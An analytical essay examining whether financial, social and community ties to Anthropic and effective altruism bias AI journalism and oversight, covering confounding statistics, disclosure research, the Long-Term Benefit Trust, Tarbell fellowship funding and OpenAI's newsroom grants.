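This calculation also removes any general tendency of tied reporters to be mild or harsh, because that tendency would affect their stories on both companies.

The 15-point gap could still be due to chance. The standard error, which measures how far a result like this tends to stray by chance, is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four groups, where p is the share of critical stories and n is the number of stories. That gives the square root of (0.21 + 0.25 + 0.2475 + 0.25)/100, or about 9.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −34 to +4 points, which includes zero. If the true gap were 15 points, a study of this size would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. To raise that chance to 80%, the researchers would need about 334 stories in each group, or more than 1,300 in total.

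Even that is probably too few, because the formula treats every story as independent. Twenty stories by one reporter tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than twenty stories by different people. There may well be few reporters who have both a documented tie to a safety-focused lab and a long list of stories about it.

A result of zero wouldn't rule out deference either. If all reporters rely on the lab for interviews and test results, reporters with and without ties to it might defer equally, and the difference between the two groups wouldn't show it. The count also misses damaging stories that reporters decided not to write.

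### How selection produces the same gap

Now suppose that the ties have no effect on anyone. Reporters who admire the lab criticise it in 20% of their stories and sceptics do so in 50%, while both criticise the rival in 50%. Admirers are more likely to make friends at the lab, so they write two thirds of the tied stories but only one sixth of the untied ones. Tied reporters therefore criticise the lab in 30% of stories (two thirds of 20 plus one third of 50), and untied reporters in 45%. The difference in differences is again −15, and collecting more stories would only make that figure more precise.

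Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed how general this problem is. They begin with a parent's question to a boy, Ian: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. Or the two might have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills might lead each of them to jump. Or they might both jump because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, as it collapses.

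If Ian and Joey became friends because they share a taste for thrills, an outsider can't see that trait, but Joey's past behaviour is a clue to it. It is therefore also a clue to Ian's character, which helps predict what Ian will do. So Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's even if neither has influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas proved that no amount of observation can separate influence from selection on a hidden trait without strong further assumptions. Taking account of Ian's own past behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Comparing a reporter's work before and after they befriend a lab's staff gives better evidence than a single snapshot, but not proof, because the same hidden disposition could lead the reporter to make those friends in March and to write more kindly about the lab in June.

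Another difficulty is that people who share a tie often share surroundings too. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. Reporters with ties to a lab may work for technology magazines that cover new models, while those without ties cover lawsuits. The reporters with ties would then write fewer critical stories whatever they thought of the lab.

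One way to separate influence from selection is to observe what decides who forms a tie. If a fellowship programme scored its applicants, for example, researchers could compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should have held much the same views when they applied. Shalizi and Thomas also mention comparing a person's contact with someone who is just as similar to that person but could not have influenced them. Any resemblance to this second individual must come from selection, and any additional resemblance to the contact is presumably influence.

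In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, Stefano DellaVigna and Johannes Hermle (2017) tested whether film critics favored their owner's studio. The media group News Corp owned both newspapers and the studio 20th Century Fox, so its critics had a reason to be kind to Fox films, and they did rate them higher than films from other studios. But the sign of bias disappeared when DellaVigna and Hermle used individual ratings from online platforms to account for the possibility that these critics just liked the sort of film Fox made. They could rule out an effect as small as one extra star, out of four, in every thirteen films, and they found no sign that the outlets were choosing to review only the studio's better films. Someone who saw only the raw ratings could have wrongly concluded that the critics were biased.

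This doesn't show that ties are harmless elsewhere. DellaVigna and Hermle suggest that the critics had reputations to protect and that a conglomerate gained little from a kind review, but a lab may gain a good deal from kind coverage before a vote on a bill. In medicine, by contrast, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) pooled reviews of research in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* and found that studies with industry sponsors were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that suited the sponsor. The odds were 22.4 times higher in observational studies, where researchers have more choices about whom to compare and how, but the difference was much smaller in randomised trials.

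The pattern fits better with bias entering where researchers have room for judgement than with sponsors simply paying for research on better drugs, which should produce a similar gap in the trials. If the same is true of AI, ties should matter less when a tester counts how often a model completes a cyber attack than when an analyst decides whether a lab's safety policy is adequate.

### Lists of connections and hand-picked cases

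An accurate list of connections between a lab and its judges can still prove only that there was an opportunity for influence. Carpenter and Moss compare claims of capture to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his son a few days before the killing. The police should talk to the son, but a jury shouldn't convict him on the quarrel alone. Likewise, an investigator can use a diagram of donors, fellows and former officials to decide where to look.

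How the compiler chose the names also matters. The field is small, so a diagram that started from OpenAI or from the industry's fiercest critics might be nearly as dense. Readers can't learn anything from the number of links around Anthropic's defenders unless someone counts the links around its opponents by the same rules.

The choice of stories causes a similar problem. In another invented case, 40 tied reporters each write 10 stories about a lab, and each story has a 45% chance of being critical, the same as for other reporters. There is about a 60% chance that at least one of the 40 will have written no more than one critical story. An accuser who later singles out that reporter is citing a record produced by chance. Carpenter and Moss recall that the economist Roger Noll made the same complaint about research on regulation. Every rule makes some people richer, so anyone who looks for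 winners will find them.

Hindsight makes it harder to tell deference from agreement. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators on the left and the right blamed captured regulators. Kwak, who thinks the banks did have too much influence, warns that a bad outcome doesn't prove that the policy was bad when officials chose it. Similarly, if a lab's assurance about a model turns out to be false, the reporters who printed it will look deferential. A fair test is whether they checked it less than they would have checked a rival lab's, given what they could have known that week. Researchers can guard against hindsight by choosing their sample before reading it, for instance every story in six newspapers about every major model release in a given year.

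### Why disclosure doesn't remove bias

News organisations and academic journals usually respond to a tie by disclosing it. Disclosure is worthwhile, since nobody could study ties without it, but it leaves readers to guess how far the tie affected the work. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, American economists and members of the public rated their belief in a research finding and then learned that its author had a conflict of interest. Their trust fell by 28% on average. It fell by 37% when the author had earned a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% when the fee was $1 million, so a fee a hundred times larger made only a modest difference. Readers seem to suspect authors of fooling themselves more than of selling results. But they have to apply the same discount to honest and biased authors, so they will be unfair to the former or too generous to the latter.

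Disclosure may also change how the person with the conflict behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people didn't discount conflicted advice enough even when they knew about the conflict, and that disclosure could make the advice worse. In experiments of this kind, advisers helped other players guess, for example, the value of a jar of coins, and earned more if the guess was too high. Some advisers who had disclosed this seem to have exaggerated more, either because they felt freer to do so once the other player had been warned or because they expected their advice to be discounted.

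Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Daylian Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good one for AI, where an analyst with ties to a lab is more likely to be sincerely mistaken than to lie. *Nothing to Declare* is more hopeful. It reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict. For example, a reporter who knows that readers will hear about a lab's hospitality may decline it.

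The person receiving advice can also feel pressure to follow it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, in which a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. Only 8% chose the ticket when he made no recommendation, and 20% when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, passengers trusted him less, yet 42% took it. Many didn't want to imply that he was biased or cost him his bonus. In a related game, compliance with bad advice fell from 84% to 52% when players learned of the conflict from a third party instead of the adviser. This pressure is probably greater for an official whose adviser discloses a tie in person than for a newspaper reader, who can ignore a reporter with ties without embarrassment.

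### A ladder of evidence

The evidence for any particular accusation can reach one of five steps, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. A tie exists. Contracts, grant records and staff lists can prove this.
2. The tied person had an opportunity to favour the lab, by covering it, advising on a bill that affected it or testing its model.
3. Tied people judged the lab more gently than untied people did, after allowing for how both groups judged its rivals.
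4. The tie caused the difference, because earlier views, the choice of stories and the lab's own record can't account for it.
5. The outcome changed as a result. An editor dropped a true story, say, or a legislature passed a different law.

Only evidence at the fourth step establishes that deference comes from a tie. Showing capture requires the fifth step, along with the evidence Carpenter and Moss require that the change harmed the public and that the industry set out to cause the change. The Revolving Door Project's count of former Biden officials at AI companies is evidence for the first step, and its details of what some of them did in office bear on the second.

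Investigators don't always have to take the steps in order. An email in which an editor drops a story to save an interview with a chief executive would settle the fourth and fifth steps for that story without any statistics, but it wouldn't show how often other editors do the same.

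## Whether a shared community softens criticism

The people involved have disclosed most of the ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, was the 67th. Amodei also advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions while sharing a group house with its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, and Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety for the US government. Three of the movement's biggest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic.

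Karnofsky has had close ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Dario and Daniela Amodei worked there for most of that time, then left in late 2020 to start Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela, and the couple lived with Dario while they were engaged. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, but *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported it after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

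Friendship alone may not explain why the movement likes Anthropic, since before 2021 the same friendships connected the movement's largest funder to OpenAI. People in the movement who later preferred Anthropic may have followed their friends, or they may have agreed with their friends' reasons for leaving OpenAI, which partly were that it seemed to be putting products ahead of safety research. Telling which would require knowing what they thought of OpenAI before the split.

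The movement also had a formal role in overseeing the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect a growing share of the seven directors, and eventually a majority. In 2025 the trustees were Zach Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely linked to the movement; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity has long received GiveWell's support.

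Only Shah remains, as chair. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other members as of October 2026: Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined in January, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

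Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. So Anthropic has a say in who oversees it, and within a year one of those overseers was working for it. Anyone who counts only the trustees with a background in effective altruism would miss this other kind of tie and conclude that the trust had become more independent.

### How Anthropic's leaders describe the link

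In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and that the phrase struck her as "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

A writer on the effective altruism movement's forum called it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic's ties to the movement were weak, and listed the pledges, the shared house, the investors and the trustees. The writer accepted that the Amodeis were free not to call themselves effective altruists, but thought they could have said that the movement's principles motivated many of their staff. The writer was less willing to trust a company on more serious matters if it was evasive about facts that anyone could look up. An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations were misleading on their own, but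 acknowledged that journalists look for damning remarks. The employee thought Anthropic was far more effective altruist in character than almost any other large company, but far less so than an actual effective altruist organisation.

Anthropic had reasons to keep its distance from effective altruism. The movement's reputation suffered badly when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and it has since become a political target. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, mentions a White House memo that accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". It also describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. His reasons may be sincere, since people do leave movements. But readers can't allow for a tie they don't know about, and in this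 case it was people inside the community who insisted on pointing it out.

### Reporters with partners and former colleagues in the field

Casey Newton writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, and hosts the podcast *Machine Gods* with Kevin Roose. Platformer's *Ethics policy*, which Newton last updated in February 2026, says that his boyfriend joined Anthropic as a software engineer in January 2025 and that the two got engaged in February 2026. The boyfriend found the job independently, and Anthropic didn't know about the relationship when he applied. He does not act as a source for Newton or pass on confidential information. They live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate.

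Newton owns no individual stocks. The policy doesn't mention whether his fiancé has shares in Anthropic, which would matter more once they marry. The company went public on 19 November 2026. The listing made many of its employees very rich, according to *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026).

Newton links to the disclosure at the top of columns about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry in general. Including competitors is sensible, because a reporter could also help Anthropic by being harsh about OpenAI. None of this shows that his coverage changed. His partner's job began in January 2025, so a researcher could compare his columns on both companies before and after that date, but one writer is unlikely to have written enough of them to show much.

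Other writers came to journalism from the movement. Shakeel Hashim, who founded the newsletter Transformer, used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. His newsletter has nonetheless published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's faults by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

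Friendship may be the most common way for a community to affect what its members write, but it is harder to disclose than a partner's job or a former employer. A reporter who has covered the same few companies for years will have friends at some of them, and few readers would want a list. Platformer has rules about gifts, travel, advertising and investments but none about friends, and it's difficult to see how a newsletter could write one.

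### How familiarity could soften a judgement

A hypothetical reporter has to decide whether Anthropic has weakened its safety policy. She learned the vocabulary of AI, including "alignment" and "x-risk" (existential risk), from people who worry about catastrophe, and she also picked up their sense of which problems are serious. She therefore asks first whether the new policy would stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon. She may not think to ask who was consulted about the policy, or why a company should be writing it.

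She then calls somebody she knows at Anthropic, who says the old rule was unworkable. She has known this person for years and has never caught them in a lie, so she is inclined to accept the explanation. The old rule depended on a measurement that Anthropic now says nobody can make reliably. She can't judge that technical claim herself, so she asks a friend at a research institute, who agrees with Anthropic. The friend trained with the people who wrote the policy and formed an opinion by talking to them.

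The writer's draft is already fairly mild before she has to consider how making it harsher would affect her socially. She will see the people she is writing about at a conference next month. If she calls the change a broken promise and has misunderstood the measurement, they will think less of her, but nobody she knows will mind if she is too mild. So she cuts a paragraph and feels she has been careful.

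This kind of deference is hard to notice because most of what she did was ordinary good reporting. She mistakenly counted her sources as independent. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If they work independently and all give the same answer, the chance that it is right is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If all three took their answer from the same colleague, the chance is only 80%, but the reporter hears three matching answers in both cases.

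*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 post on the effective altruism forum, describes a similar effect on people who join Anthropic. ("Moloch" is the community's name for a trap in which sensible individual choices add up to a bad result.) They gradually absorb the company's view of what safety means, because their colleagues, their friends and the groups they fund all reinforce it. The author says that what feels to staff like learning may look to outsiders like narrowing, and admits that the two are hard to tell apart. A commenter pointed out that much of the agreement must exist before anyone is hired, since the people who apply are those who believe in Anthropic's approach.

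### What researchers have found about the community

The main academic account of the AI safety community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied how it produces knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community has a continuing voice in all of them.

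In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that newcomers to the community read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. She said they post research on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think time is short. The community also has its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, she added, so a journalist can find a funder, an expert and a survey that seem separate but all come from the same community.

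The study supports the claims about vocabulary and borrowed judgement, but it doesn't show that anyone treats Anthropic gently. It describes how the community holds together and doesn't compare what its members say about different labs. An epistemic community can also be right. Climate scientists share training, journals and some funders, and few people dismiss them for that. Ahmed is a critic who thinks that universities and other institutions fell for hype, so her description isn't neutral.

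Later work has mostly built on this account without testing it against coverage of the labs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and warns of monoculture. It proposes a code under which researchers would publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. The reporter in the example could then ask someone with no friends at Anthropic to look at the measurement. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Ahmed's work to stress overlapping funding, and criticizes companies for designing their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation.

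*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers from AI safety and from AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. It found that researchers connected mainly with others in their own field, and that the links between the two fields were fragile. So a reporter who starts with one safety researcher and follows their recommendations will probably keep meeting safety researchers. But the study covers academic papers, so it can't show how these researchers judge a company.

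### What insiders write about Anthropic

The attacks on Anthropic in the replies to abrahamrowe's post were not unusual for the community's forums. One long post discusses the founders' years at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. It argues that he and his colleagues set off the race they said they feared by making these models so much larger so quickly, then made it worse by founding a competitor. *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety* asks why effective altruists are friendly with Anthropic at all, given what they believe about the dangers of AI.

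Other criticism depends on knowledge that few outsiders have. In October 2026, loops (2026) examined Anthropic's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The trust elected four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, two of them the Amodeis. The chief executive could break a tie. The certificate gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, but the trust agreement is private, and loops presumed that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. A reader who knew only that the trust could appoint most of the board would have thought the trust more secure than these details suggest.

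Some insiders have given up money as well as goodwill. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before his shares vested, and warned publicly that the labs were gambling with human survival. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he took either job, and that a network of effective altruists helped orchestrate the publicity. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI and has little sympathy for people who want to stop it, but if he is right, the community amplified criticism of Anthropic.

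The testimony on the other side is weaker than one might expect, because most of it is about other people. A commenter on the post about Anthropic's candour worried that members of the movement might go easy on Anthropic, or criticise OpenAI more harshly, because their allies held so much Anthropic stock. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction. The lack of confessions is also only weak evidence against softening, since people who withhold criticism rarely say so.

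There is better evidence that critics can speak but get no answer. A commenter on *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, who had read the forum almost daily for years, estimated that similar posts appeared about once a month. The commenter said these posts usually got between 20 and 50 votes and that powerful people in the movement almost never engaged with them. The post about Anthropic's candour did better, with a score of 283 and a reply from an employee, while the one by loops scored 18 and had no comments.

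An organisation's actions may matter more than its members' writing. When the long post about the founders appeared, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement, was still recommending that talented engineers join Anthropic. Losing good applicants would hurt the company more than a hostile essay would. 80,000 Hours may have thought that careful engineers would do more good inside the company than outside it. Still, recommendations like this one are a good place to look for deference, and one check is whether the charity treated OpenAI the same way when OpenAI's record was similar.

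*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* suggests another test that doesn't depend on anyone's tone. If Anthropic's wealth is making its overseers timid, funding for groups that call for binding limits on AI developers should grow more slowly over the next five years than funding for other safety groups. The author would also expect Anthropic shares to supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety charities by then. Government and older foundations might prevent that by giving more, and the author would be glad if they did. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, already concludes that the movement is too close to the companies, and wants humanists to lead instead.

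### Reporters outside the community

We can't infer much from this about a general reporter who covers AI one week and phone companies the next. She has no old friends at Anthropic and doesn't worry about awkward encounters at conferences. But she can't check technical claims herself, so she has to rely on someone else's judgement, and on a deadline she probably won't find an 18-point post about a certificate of incorporation. She may go easy on Anthropic out of ignorance, but then she would probably go easy on OpenAI too.

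A journalist who calls Anthropic's critics within the AI safety community will hear harsh things about whether the company has kept its promises on catastrophic risk. She is less likely to hear that catastrophic risk shouldn't be the first concern, because the people who think so mostly work in a different field with few links to this one. She could then criticize Anthropic severely while still accepting the company's own account of what matters. A researcher counting critical stories would record hers as tough coverage. To notice the missing criticism, the researcher would have to look at whom she called, who recommended them, and which questions she never asked.

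## Whether donors' money steers news coverage

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters who work in other organisations' newsrooms. Most of its money comes from donors who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and its two largest funding sources are linked to early investors in Anthropic. This makes Tarbell a good place to check whether donors steer coverage of AI labs.

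### How the fellowship works

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2022. Under the terms in its *Fellowship*, fellows train full-time in AI and journalism for three months, including a week-long summit, and then work as reporters in a host newsroom for nine months. Fellows earn between $75,000 and $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000. Some stay at the newsroom for another year, and Tarbell has paid for such extensions.

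The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. In a fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (2025) said it planned to have 20 in 2026 and had already made 25 placements of early-career journalists. Hosts have included Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times, the South China Morning Post and *Time*, which has had four fellows.

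Editors at the host newsroom direct the fellows' work. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media confirmed this to Tani, though none would discuss them on the record. Tarbell has its influence earlier, when it gives applicants a work test and an interview before any newsroom meets them, and when it designs the course that successful applicants take. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But people who fear AI are probably more likely than others to have studied it and to want a year of reporting on it, so applicants may tend to share that fear even if nobody asks what they believe.

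Tarbell openly wants more coverage of AI's dangers. In its appeal, it lists journalists' scepticism about large-scale risks from AI among the reasons newsrooms neglect the subject, and attributes that scepticism mainly to how few journalists have studied the evidence. It hopes that every major newsroom will eventually have reporters who understand those risks. Open Philanthropy, its main donor, categorised an early grant for the fellowship as "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", so the grant was meant to enlarge that community as well as to help a struggling trade.

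Neither document asks for favorable coverage of any company. The appeal says that where there is no regulation, journalists can hold AI companies to their own published safety policies. Anthropic would be an obvious subject for such reporting.

### From the donors to the lab

Open Philanthropy's early grant of $575,000 went to Training for Good, a charity Crosson had co-founded. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*, which seems to be a later copy of the same record, gives the amount as $999,000 after an update in February 2025. Much larger sums followed, and Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records almost $26 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026.

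| Funder | Total given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | $39,193 | 0.2% |

The shares are approximate because the database draws on public sources and misses some donors. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists one that the database misses, the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. But no plausible omission would change Tarbell's dependence on one foundation.

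Dustin Moskovitz, one of that foundation's two main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives to Tarbell through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 97% of the recorded money came from Tallinn or the foundation. The money went from the donors to Tarbell and then to reporters, without going through Anthropic.

The investments gave both men a financial reason to want Anthropic to do well. How strong that reason is now depends on who holds the shares. An investor who owns them personally gets richer when the price rises. If a charity holds them, the investor gains nothing, but the charity has more to give away, and the groups it supports have some reason to hope that Anthropic does well.

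Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is unlikely to explain the giving, since Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. He probably backed both the company and the fellowship because he was worried about AI. Favorable coverage by a junior reporter at the Los Angeles Times would also be an inefficient way to raise the value of a company this size. A reporter who wanted to please the donors would have to guess whether they preferred praise of Anthropic or tough reporting on all the labs, and Tarbell's published aims suggest they prefer tough reporting.

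### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

The best-known dispute over Tarbell's money concerned OpenAI. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company said they had received subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony). They called the demands overly broad and thought they were meant to intimidate. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk and suggested that he had links to its critics.

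The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported the same accusation from Encode, a subpoena recipient that had helped draft SB 53. OpenAI had asked Encode about its financial backers and any contact with Musk. Encode's Nathan Calvin replied that Musk had never funded the group or spoken to it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the subpoenas were intimidation and said they were meant to preserve evidence for the lawsuit.

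The reporter on the NBC story was a Tarbell fellow. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and appeared in the story, helped to fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the story. Tani, who revealed the complaint that December, wrote that OpenAI was frustrated about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. OpenAI declined to comment to him. Crosson said OpenAI was trying to discredit independent journalism instead of addressing the story's findings.

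The story presented the institute as a target of OpenAI's legal tactics, and the institute had given money to Tarbell, the organisation that paid the reporter. OpenAI was right that readers should have been told this from the start. It is much harder to believe that the money changed the story. The institute's $150,000 is less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded income up to 2026, though its share would have been higher in October 2025. The subpoenas existed, other outlets were writing about them, and NBC's editors had their own reasons to want the story.

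The added disclosure also covered only the smaller of two conflicts, the one involving the Future of Life Institute. Readers didn't learn from it that most of Tarbell's money traces to people who had invested in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. This larger conflict is also more distant, since Anthropic wasn't the subject of the story and hadn't paid for it. But a newsroom that discloses only the donors named in a story will often leave out the one who supplies most of the money.

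Tani thought some of the fellows' work was interesting and newsworthy, but that editors should think twice about taking reporters paid by an outside group with a view on a major story. His own employer, Semafor, had a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani did not say why.

### Ties at Vox, *Time* and other outlets

Some outlets have links to Anthropic's investors that don't run through Tarbell. Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox with roots in effective altruism, has disclosed in its AI stories that the BEMC Foundation funds part of its work, and that the foundation's major funder was an early investor in Anthropic. The same notice discloses that Vox Media has a partnership with OpenAI, so anyone who suspects the section of favouring companies it has links to would have to expect it to favour both Anthropic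 and OpenAI.

*Time* has more ties than most outlets. When it covered Anthropic in 2024, it disclosed that the company's investors included Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owned the magazine. That year it also signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI. It has had four Tarbell fellows, and a former executive editor, Naina Bajekal, now runs communications at Coefficient Giving. If a researcher found that *Time* was gentle with Anthropic, it would be almost impossible to tell whether the cause was the owner, the fellows or the editors' outlook. Bajekal's move is especially weak evidence about coverage, because many editors go into public relations and the job could have affected her editing only if she expected it while she was still at the magazine.

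The Argument, a centre-left magazine, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The Washington Examiner noted that the magazine had since run pieces on AI, including one arguing that people should be able to sue AI companies and a favourable review of a book that accuses those companies of risking human extinction. The Examiner saw this as part of a pattern in which effective altruists fund outlets that share their concerns. But if the grant influenced these articles, it did so to the detriment of Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested. Easier lawsuits would expose Anthropic as well as its rivals, and the book's accusation covers every company trying to build superhuman AI.

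Tarbell also publishes a newsletter, Transformer, funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states a belief that society may be close to building AI that would transform it and could endanger it on a large scale, and says the newsletter covers AI "through that lens". The funders play no part in choosing or reviewing stories. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company can't report on that company but can write about its competitors with a disclosure, though Transformer doesn't disclose friendships.

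This openness helps readers see where to be careful. They would want a second source, for example, on whether Coefficient Giving's grants have made critics of Anthropic more timid.

### Newsrooms that take money from OpenAI

OpenAI was funding journalism when it complained to NBC. In 2023 it gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news organisations, and up to $5 million in credits to use its technology. In October 2024 it began paying for AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, the nonprofit that owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Microsoft matched its contribution. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reported that OpenAI committed a further $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in September 2026. Microsoft hadn't decided whether to continue after its current funding ends in 2027.

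These programmes pay for different work from Tarbell's. Lenfest's fellows are engineers, and by September 2026 the programme had placed them in 11 American newsrooms. One built a chatbot that searches the Inquirer's archive back to the 1970s, and two other newsrooms adapted it. The engineers don't write stories about OpenAI, so they have fewer chances than Tarbell fellows to slant coverage of the company.

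However, the money comes directly from a company that these newsrooms cover. The Inquirer recently used AI to process more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. Its technology chief, Matt Boggie, said he would rather use the credits for such work than pay for it himself. An editor who depends on that help knows which company might withdraw it. Part of the gift is also OpenAI's own product, so a newsroom may end up building its tools around it.

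The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* allows corporate donations but says that journalism paid for by philanthropy must protect its independence, "both real and perceived". There is no good evidence that OpenAI's money has softened coverage in the newsrooms that received it. Anyone who excuses those newsrooms for lack of evidence should excuse Tarbell's hosts too. A direct payment from OpenAI is at least as much cause for concern as Tarbell's indirect link to Anthropic.

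### What foundations change in a newsroom

Researchers were studying donors' influence on journalism before AI became a big story. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright (2019), in *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, interviewed people involved in foundation-funded international news. They found that the foundations didn't try to dictate what journalists wrote, but that their money led journalists to take on tasks outside reporting. It also led them to produce longer stories on particular themes, outside the day's main news, that might have a visible effect.

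Patrick Ferrucci and Jacob Nelson were more worried in *The New Advertisers* (2019), which was also based on interviews. They concluded that foundations can influence nonprofit newsrooms in something like the way people once feared advertisers would. News organizations have long kept advertising staff away from editors, but they have less practice keeping out donors whose aims their editors admire.

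Neither study was about AI, and neither tested whether reporters were kinder to a company in which a donor had invested. A journalist who had softened a story to please a funder also might not admit it in an interview, or even know it. But the studies suggest that donors influence coverage mainly by deciding which subjects get a reporter.

The same thing happens at the Pulitzer Center, which has the opposite view of AI risk. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the Center complained that technology companies were capturing the media through grants and promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives". Its nine new fellows receive up to $25,000 each to investigate data centres and other infrastructure, the AI models that governments use, and surveillance. For the first time, each must also write a plan for how the reporting will have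 an impact, the sort of extra task that Scott, Bunce and Wright described.

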